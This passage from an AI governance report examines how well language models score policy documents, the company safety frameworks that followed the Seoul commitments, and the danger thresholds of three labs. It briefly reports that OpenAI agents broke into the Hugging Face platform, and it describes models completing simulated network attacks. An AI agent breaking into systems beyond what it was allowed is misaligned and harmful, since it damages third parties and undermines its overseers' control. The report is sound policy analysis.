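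Content authentication, which covers watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated material, scored low in every pair, while safety science and international cooperation scored comparatively high. But the models' scores often differed, most of all for content authentication and for several categories in a Canadian research report. The differences between Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were especially large, and Nemotron's scores tended to differ from those of the other models. Using only one of the five models would have produced noticeably different results.

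Three AI safety researchers then scored two of the pairs by hand. Both pairs included the UK agenda, one with President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and the other with the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The table shows all three raters' scores for five of the categories, and the average for all 15.

| Similarity to the UK research agenda | 2023 executive order | 2025 Action Plan |
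|---|---|---|
| Content authentication | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Safety evaluation and red-teaming | 4, 3, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Safety science | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
| Inclusive access | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 4 |
| International cooperation | 1, 2, 1 | 4, 5, 2 |
| Average of all 15 categories | 1.84 | 2.56 |

The models' scores differed from the raters' by 1 to 2 points on average. Semitsu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their prompts, which contained no worked examples or detailed scoring guide. They recommend the crosswalk as an aid to human reviewers.

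### A gap of one to two points

A gap of this size is large on a scale of 0 to 5. A program that ignored the documents and gave every category a 2 would have differed from the raters' scores by an average of 1.1 points. None of the five models can have done much better, and some did considerably worse.

The models may still have ranked the categories sensibly while scoring all of them too high or too low. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models tend to give higher marks than experts, but that their marks can still help to rank documents and that researchers can adjust them to the human scale. An average gap does not distinguish a model that consistently scores one point too high from one whose errors are random. A rank correlation would help to distinguish them, but Semitsu and colleagues do not report one.

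They describe agreement among the human raters as high, on the grounds that the spread of scores was generally small. For scores like these, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient, which compares differences between items with differences between raters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the version for a single rater's scores:

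ICC = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSR − MSE))

Here n is the number of items (15 categories) and k is the number of raters (3). MSI measures how much the average score varies between categories, MSR measures how much it varies between raters, and MSE measures the remaining disagreement. A value of 1 means the raters gave identical scores. For the executive order, the published scores give (4.28 − 0.42) / (4.28 + 0.84 − 0.07) = 0.76. For the Action Plan, the same calculation gives 0.53. By a common rule of thumb, 0.76 is good and 0.53 is moderate.

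The raters differed by an average of 0.8 points, so some of the gap between models and humans reflects the difficulty of the task. They also worked from activities that ChatGPT-5.2 had extracted and from model-written summaries, which probably made their ratings more alike than if the three had read the documents afresh.

The scale itself is probably not the cause. Li and colleagues had twelve people and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the two groups agreed most closely on 0–5. On every scale, each group was highly consistent internally, but the two agreed less well with each other. Models' scores therefore need to be checked against people's even when several models agree.

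### Similarity to one British research agenda

Even perfectly accurate scores would be hard to interpret, because the 15 categories mix goals with instruments. Inclusive access is mostly a goal, while watermarking and red-teaming are instruments. Testing is a goal for a testing institute but an instrument in a law, so a score of 4 for safety evaluation could match one document's goal with another's instrument.

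The choice of reference document also affects the results. A testing institute's research agenda covers safety science at length and has little on labelling AI-generated images, so low scores for content authentication do not show that governments disagree about watermarks. Two of the other nine documents could contain identical rules on watermarks, and the study would not have detected this because it compared those nine only with the UK agenda, leaving out the 36 pairs among them. Two documents that each score 3 against the agenda may also overlap with different parts of it and have nothing in common with each other.

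A score of 0 can have three causes: both documents cover the category but differ completely, only one covers it, or neither does. The third case is the joint-absence problem from the environmental study, and here joint absence counts as dissimilarity. A document compared with itself would therefore score 0 in every category it left out. The models had instructions to flag missing categories, so zeros caused by missing categories would be easy to report separately.

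Some zeros may come from the extraction step. All three raters gave the 2023 executive order a 0 for inclusive access, although it had a section on equity and civil rights. The UK agenda must have had some activity in this category, since the Action Plan scored 3 or 4 against that agenda. ChatGPT-5.2 may have filed the order's equity measures elsewhere, because it could assign each activity to only one category. Semitsu and colleagues did not test this step. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) found that language models sometimes invented, merged or left out measures when extracting them from documents, and concluded that the models were too unreliable for this task.

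The crosswalk does not measure convergence, because it compares each pair of documents only once. The two American documents come closest to a series over time, and they show how misleading such a series could be. The human averages for their comparisons with the British agenda rise from 1.84 for the 2023 executive order to 2.56 for the 2025 plan, but this does not show that US policy moved towards the agenda. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the plan he published six months later included removing regulatory barriers to AI. The plan may well cover more of the agenda's topics than the order did, but that does not mean it agrees with the agenda on policy.

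The prompts instructed ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the direction of each activity from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong encouragement), but the published results leave these ratings out. The ratings would help to distinguish a document promoting an activity from one opposing it, but they would not separate a duty from a recommendation, since a government can strongly encourage safety tests without requiring them.

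### Testing the method before trusting the scores

To measure agreement on instruments and settings, researchers would need to code them separately from topics. A model could do this by filling in the grid used above for summit declarations. *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026) takes a step towards such separate coding with universities' rules on AI. It uses embeddings to measure how similar the policies are, and separately examines their verbs to judge how restrictive they are.

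Two people should also code a random sample by hand, without seeing the model's answers. Simple percentages of agreement flatter them when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose each coder marks 10 per cent of statements as binding. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

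Coders who agree on 90 per cent of these statements have a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of coders and with ordered scales. Researchers should report it for each question, since agreement can vary widely within a study. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026), two people grading an AI system's answers reached at least 0.97 on relevance but only about 0.65 on conciseness.

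The best recent example of checking a language model against human coders is *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. GPT-5.2 classified 7,085 passages, and people independently coded a random sample of 500. Agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk, measured by kappa, was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and individual coders and 0.43 to 0.72 between coders. The average overlap in which risks they labelled was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and individual coders and 0.48 to 0.64 between coders. A human reviewer still made the final decision on every risk for every company.

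GPT-5.2 thus did about as well as a person, while the crosswalk's models did barely as well as always giving the same score. Saeri and colleagues used a stronger model, but they also asked an easier question. Whether a passage mentions a risk has a fairly definite answer, whereas "limited overlap" and "partial overlap" are hard for anyone to tell apart. Agreement also tends to be highest on whether something is present, so their success does not show that models can code obligations or thresholds equally well.

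Semitsu and colleagues recommend averaging the results of several models or taking a majority vote. This is a useful precaution that evens out the quirks of individual models, but it leaves any error they share. Researchers also need a standard for deciding which model is right when they diverge. Carvão and colleagues gave six commercial models the same prompt and found that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 scored the EU's Digital Markets Act at 100 for antitrust and almost nothing for industrial policy. Their own embedding method gave it 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. They suggest that the commercial models miss secondary themes, but the embedding method may equally be finding a little of every theme in every law. They had no expert scores for the same documents with which to test either explanation.

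The choice of model and prompt can also change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and various prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31 per cent of cases, most often when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. With a free choice of model and prompt, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but in these tests greater accuracy reduced the risk without removing it. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. They also found that 100 human labels alone protected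 against false positives better than 100,000 labels from a model.

Pairs whose answer is already known provide another test. Earlier cases in this report supply several.

| Pair | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A document and itself | 5 in every category it covers |
| The draft and final New Delhi declarations, which differ only in spelling and grammar | 5 in every category they cover |
| The same two documents in reverse order | No change |
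| A law and a copy in which every "must" becomes "may" | Same topics, much lower similarity on obligation |
| The Seoul ministers' plan to work on thresholds, and the press release calling it an agreement to develop them | Same topic, different obligation |
| The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations | Low similarity on catastrophic risk |

A method that fails on the altered law can still sort documents by topic, but it cannot measure agreement on instruments.

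Some projects have expanded before finishing such checks. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot with MIT researchers that compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The team then used one of the models to classify more than 950 governance documents, a total that has since passed 1,000. "Governance failure" was the risk that came up most often. But MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to overestimate how much documents cover when they contain governance-related language, which could explain why this category ranked first. The initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* adds that most of the documents are American and that a systematic validation is still under way.

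Researchers who use a tested method to measure convergence should score all the documents, old and new, with the same model and prompt. If they scored the 2023 texts with a 2023 model and the 2026 texts with its successor, a change in the model could look like a change in policy.

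## Company safety frameworks after the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to set their own thresholds for severe risk. Ministers at the summit only planned to work on such thresholds. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later.

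Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk would be intolerable, how the company would keep risks below that level, and what it would do if it could not. "In the extreme", companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to assign internal responsibility for this work and report publicly on their progress. The companies thus agreed on a goal and several instruments, but each could choose its own settings.

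### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies before the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. By late 2025, twelve companies had such policies according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and "at least 12" according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

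METR does not count IBM, which has only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing, and two of them had made little progress by mid-2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

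Company safety frameworks are one of the few cases in AI governance where researchers can directly measure convergence on having a policy, because they can compare the same twenty companies at two dates.

| | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a framework | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Pairs in which both have one | 2% | 35% |
| Pairs alike if joint absence counts | 73% | 49% |

As in the environmental study, the result reverses depending on whether joint absence counts as agreement. The stricter rule, which does not count it, is easier to defend here because all twenty companies promised to publish a framework, so the fact that two have not yet done so doesn't show that they agree to do without one.

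### METR's nine elements

METR has compared the contents of the frameworks since August 2024, when it had three to work with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the December edition, covers all twelve. It records which frameworks contain each of nine elements and quotes the relevant passages. Its table gives these counts:

| Element | All 12 frameworks | The 9 published after the first three | Missing from |
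|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 8 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | 9 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 6 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 4 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
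| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 6 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | 9 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 9 | None |

(A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.)

METR drew its list of elements from the first three frameworks, so it is no surprise that those three contain all nine. The third column excludes them, which makes it a fairer measure of how far the structure spread. All the later frameworks cover safeguards, accountability and updating, but only just over half include a condition for halting development. The list also omits any new elements that later companies introduced and came to share.

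Eleven of the twelve companies set conditions for halting development or deployment, but only six set conditions for both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Magic and NVIDIA set them only for development, and Amazon, Naver and xAI only for deployment. Readers could miss this difference because METR's summary still describes the policies as setting conditions for halting both, as the original three did.

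Some of the entries rest on weak wording. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds based on a document describing thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR also defines accountability as an "intention" to set up internal and external oversight. This standard is easy to meet, which helps explain why all twelve companies meet it.

### The halting condition in three current frameworks

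Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all count as having conditions for halting development and deployment. Their current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | A "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A model at a "critical capability level" whose remaining risk is not acceptable |
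| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | No body clearly able to stop a release without the executives |
| Evidence | A risk report, with outside review in some cases | Capability tests | "Early warning" tests and a safety case |
| Main exception | A less careful rival has such a model or soon will | OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security matches that of comparable models |

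Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that passes its threshold for automated AI research, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if even one competitor with such a model cannot make that case. The promises also do not cover models that pass only the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic commits to particular safeguards instead. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

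The evidence for such a decision comes from risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, can also ask for a review. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already pose.

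OpenAI's wording is the firmest of the three. At the Critical level, its framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt ends. Company leaders can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. When the framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

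For a model that could help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. Further development requires only that the model have the recommended level of security, or a level that Google DeepMind judges adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. When deciding on release, the company may also consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already public. The Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

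METR's table lists the same element for all three frameworks, but they would often lead to different decisions. Suppose a company finds that its new model could help experts create a novel pathogen, and a rival has already released a similar model with weak protection. Under OpenAI's framework, development stops unless OpenAI has written a suitable standard. Under Google DeepMind's, development can continue if the weights are secure enough. Anthropic's promises to delay do not apply in this case.

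A halt can also stop only part of the work. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Under stricter security, it continued some training and testing of Astra, a model that might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold.

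It is hard to tell whether the halting condition played any part in this. OpenAI's announcement cites the preliminary evidence about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but it does not mention the instruction to halt. In November the company released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The framework allows the release of Critical models if the safeguards are sufficient.

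### Full coverage, low scores

METR records whether an element is present, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored how fully the same twelve companies had worked out their commitments. It used 65 weighted criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. For each company and criterion, 780 combinations in all, it gave a percentage score, supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement.

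Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion.

| | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
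| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling helps separate what companies have not done from what nobody yet knows how to do. The gap is largest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow practices such as internal audit from other industries, and at least one company has already adopted many of them. Even the imaginary company scores only 39 per cent for risk analysis, perhaps partly because the science is immature.

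Almost all the companies were weak in three areas. Most scored near zero on plans for finding risks not yet identified. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often using words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. For loss of control over an AI system, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards. Most also avoided a firm commitment to pause, using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

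These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's framework contains all nine of METR's elements but earns about a third of the marks in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. The difference is clearest for accountability, which METR found in all twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve a zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. A framework can have the accountability element by stating that the company intends to involve its board and outside experts, without saying who could stop a launch.

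The value of the percentages depends on the criteria, which adapt practices from nuclear power, aviation and finance, as set out in earlier work by Siméon Campos and others. Campos is also one of the evaluators. A company that thinks these industries are a poor model for AI could reject both the criteria and the low scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents. But they publish their reasoning for every score, so a critic can dispute individual scores without dismissing the whole evaluation.

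The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies under the same four headings in mid-2026. Anthropic again came first, with a B− for its framework. Its ranking is more informative than the difference between the B− and the earlier 34 per cent, because the experts read a later version and used a different scale. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks but both received a D−, largely because of Chinese regulation. xAI, which has published one, received only a slightly higher grade, a D, so a count of published frameworks would exaggerate the difference between xAI and Z.ai.

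### Independent judgement or a common template

Companies might have arrived at a similar structure because safety requires it. Other dangerous industries also set limits, prepare safeguards and assign responsibility, and a competent team starting from scratch would probably do the same. Companies were also seeing similar evidence. METR lists biological or chemical weapons among the threats covered by eleven of the twelve frameworks, and OpenAI had found in tests that o1-preview could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats.

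The history of these frameworks points more towards a common template. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes its writer's work with METR that year to develop and pitch it. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023. Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The early frameworks therefore cannot have been modelled on the Seoul text, and were more likely a model for it. METR has since written example frameworks for other companies to consult.

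The companies also acknowledge some borrowing. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI writes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Meta published its framework after OpenAI's first version, so a later framework also influenced the revision of an earlier one. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as part of the discussion that informed its own framework.

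The Seoul text probably did more to get frameworks published than to shape them. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, the year of the deadline. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not sign the commitments and have no frameworks, but Z.ai signed and has none either, so the absence may reflect a difference between Chinese and Western companies rather than the effect of signing. The commitments cover eight of METR's nine elements in some form. The ninth, testing that draws out a model's full capabilities, is also the rarest in the frameworks, but it appears in only one fewer framework than the next rarest element, so this is weak evidence that the text influenced their content.

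Researchers could separate the explanations better by tracing copied wording through dated versions than by listing shared headings. They could pick out unusual phrases, find the earliest version that contains each one, and see who used it next. They would have to set aside phrases that appear in the Seoul text, METR's examples or a relevant law, because two companies could have taken them from there. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds", for example, closely resembles Google DeepMind's earlier "Critical Capability Levels", which suggests borrowing, although "critical" is a common word in risk management. Internal drafts written before a company had seen its rivals' policies would be even better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

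Present evidence suggests that companies took most of their shared headings from the template but relied more on their own judgement for what they wrote under them. Cohere's framework covers insecure code and unlawful discrimination, NVIDIA's covers persuasion as well as weapons, and neither uses capability thresholds. Those thresholds are the best-known part of the template, so a company that was merely copying would have had little reason to leave them out. A company may also follow a template because it thinks the template is right, so even clear proof of copying would not show that it had exercised no judgement.

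### How the frameworks changed in 2026

METR based its December 2025 counts on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. Under version 2.2, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made its promises to delay depend on what competitors did.

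Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. The argument is serious, but if every company adopts it, each can continue because another has, and none is obliged to stop first. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is meant to prevent this, but in a close race no company is likely to have clear evidence of one. Stelling and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

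*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a more favourable view of the change. GovAI argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow in practice. It also worries that others will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. This trend began before Anthropic's rewrite, since OpenAI's exception for rival releases dates from April 2025.

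All three frameworks compared above now make some allowance for what rivals do, so the leading companies' halting conditions have become more alike in that respect. This is convergence towards weaker commitments, and METR's table would not show it. Anthropic's policy, for example, would probably keep its entries for halting development and halting deployment, because it still has conditions for both.

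Other revisions brought the frameworks closer together without weakening them. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels", which prompt action before a model becomes critically dangerous. OpenAI already had two tiers. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update also raised the standard of security against misuse. Law may explain some of this convergence, since the EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to define measurable tiers of risk. In May, OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also separates its legal compliance from its voluntary policy. Anyone updating METR's table will have to decide which of these documents to count.

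The three companies have also moved towards a similar kind of evidence. Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it came to see such lists as too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for models at its critical levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reported that the company had introduced safety cases too. An argument can cover circumstances that a fixed list would miss, but it gives outsiders less to check in advance. At all three companies, the final judgement on whether the argument is good enough is still largely internal.

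## Where Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI set their danger thresholds

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a company's framework requires further action, so it is the closest equivalent to a setting in these documents. Companies whose frameworks all contain capability thresholds can still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before they act. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and tries to turn them into common minimum levels that an outsider could check.

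The table summarises the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared. It comes from versions 3.0 (cyber) and 3.2 (the rest) of Anthropic's framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and version 2 of OpenAI's. Two of the three frameworks had changed by the time the paper appeared on 20 July 2026. Google DeepMind had replaced version 3.0 with 3.1 in April. Anthropic had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, effective 26 May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's version 2, from April 2025, was still current.

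| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, lower | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets |
| Cyber, upper | None | None | Critical: attacks many well-defended systems by new means with little or no human help |
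| Biological, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create known threats |
| Biological, upper | Significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond COVID-19 (since revised) | None | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job unaided |
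| Automated research | AI progress at double the rate expected without AI's contribution | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

On cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same danger, and that Google DeepMind has no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind calls its threshold a "critical capability level", although it corresponds to OpenAI's High. Its newer "tracked" levels are lower than that threshold, so they do not match OpenAI's Critical level either.

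Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described a cyber danger but left its threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. This mattered in April 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic had models that could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed it as High, added safeguards and opened an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. Anthropic could choose to restrict the model, but its policy contained no cyber threshold that required it to.

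The lower biological thresholds are the most alike, and Anterola and colleagues find that they mean much the same at all three companies. But the companies have reached different judgments under them. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as past its threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as past its High threshold, both as a precaution, without conclusive evidence. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. This may reflect differences in the models, in the burden of proof, or in both. Even with identical thresholds, a company that acts unless it can rule out a danger will act sooner than one that waits for evidence of it.

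The wording is also imprecise. In its April 2026 test report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that, read literally, "many models already" gave the significant help described in its upper biological threshold. It did not think this reading captured the risk it had in mind, and it expected to revise the text. Anthropic published version 3.3 a month later.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all share a lower biological threshold, but only two of them share an upper one. Only two share a lower cyber threshold, and no two share an upper cyber threshold. All three have a threshold for automated research, which is the only one stated as a rate of progress, but each chose a different rate.

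### A dangerous ability or a dangerous result

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's describes how much harm the model would add. A tester can check OpenAI's thresholds with the model and a suitable test, but checking Google DeepMind's also requires estimates of who will have access, how many of them will attack someone, how well the victims can defend themselves, and what the attackers could have done without the model.

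The same model can therefore cross one kind of threshold and not the other. A model that can attack well-defended networks has that ability whether twenty engineers or a million people can use it, but the expected harm is very different. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, a second one adds less harm, so it might stay below a harm threshold that the first crossed, even though it would still cross a capability threshold.

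Harm thresholds are closer to what people worry about, and when a model reaches one, the company can restrict access instead of abandoning the model. But they make it easier for a company to argue that its model is safe, because most of the estimates concern things outside the laboratory.

### Converting thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as the common unit for cyber and biological risk. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the chance of success (P) and the harm per success (h). They subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI, then adjust for how the company releases the model:

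added harm = s × (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

The subscript 0 means without the model and 1 means with it. The exposure factor, s, is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. It is lower if only vetted customers can use it, and higher if the company publishes the weights, since users can then remove the safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of attack, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do $2 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million. With a new model on public release, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed 8 per cent of the time, which raises the harm to $240 million. The model has added $140 million. If the limit on added harm is $50 million, the result depends on the release:

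| Release | Exposure factor | Added harm | Over the harm limit? | Over a capability threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $280 million | Yes | Yes |
| Public access | 1 | $140 million | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted customers | 0.1 | $14 million | No | Yes |

The last column assumes that the model has the ability named in the capability threshold. A weaker model with no impressive abilities could still cause serious harm. For example, if it helped with a common, minor fraud and raised the success rate of 100,000 attempts from 5 to 6 per cent, and each successful fraud caused $100,000 of harm, it would add $100 million of harm.

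The exposure factor has to apply only to the added harm. One of the paper's general formulas applies it to all the harm from AI-assisted attacks. In the example, that would put total harm under vetted access at $24 million, well below the $100 million that criminals were causing before the model existed. The paper's cyber calculations avoid this by scaling only the harm from extra attacks.

### An illustrative figure for cyber risk

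For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack and estimate how many extra attempts a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause, and how many would succeed. They compare the results with $1 billion, a figure taken from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk.

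| Release of a model at the level of Mythos Preview | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion |

Only the $500 billion total comes from outside evidence. Anterola and colleagues chose the shares of the ten attack types to add up to that total, and used their own values for the exposure factors and the increases in attacks. They acknowledge this, call the results illustrative and warn against using them to decide on a release. They also claim that their main conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the inputs, but the sensitivity table they cite varies only the $500 billion.

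The conclusion about public access is more robust than the one about trusted customers. The figure for public access would stay above $1 billion even if the central estimate were 60 times too high. The figure for trusted customers would pass $1 billion if vetting let through just over three times as much risk as assumed, and nobody has measured how much it lets through. To reach $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. This is a useful target for an auditor, though the exact percentage depends on all the other guesses.

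A larger problem is that the total barely depends on the ability that the companies' thresholds concern. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and common malware. By the paper's figures, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, and GPT-5.5 would add $55.9 billion. All these totals are far above $1 billion, so comparing them with that figure cannot show which model is dangerous enough to need new safeguards.

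The benchmark is part of the problem. California's figure applies to a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues add up a year of mostly small crimes around the world. One billion dollars is 0.2 per cent of $500 billion, and a popular new payment app could plausibly increase fraud by that much. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use California's figure only as a rough reference point.

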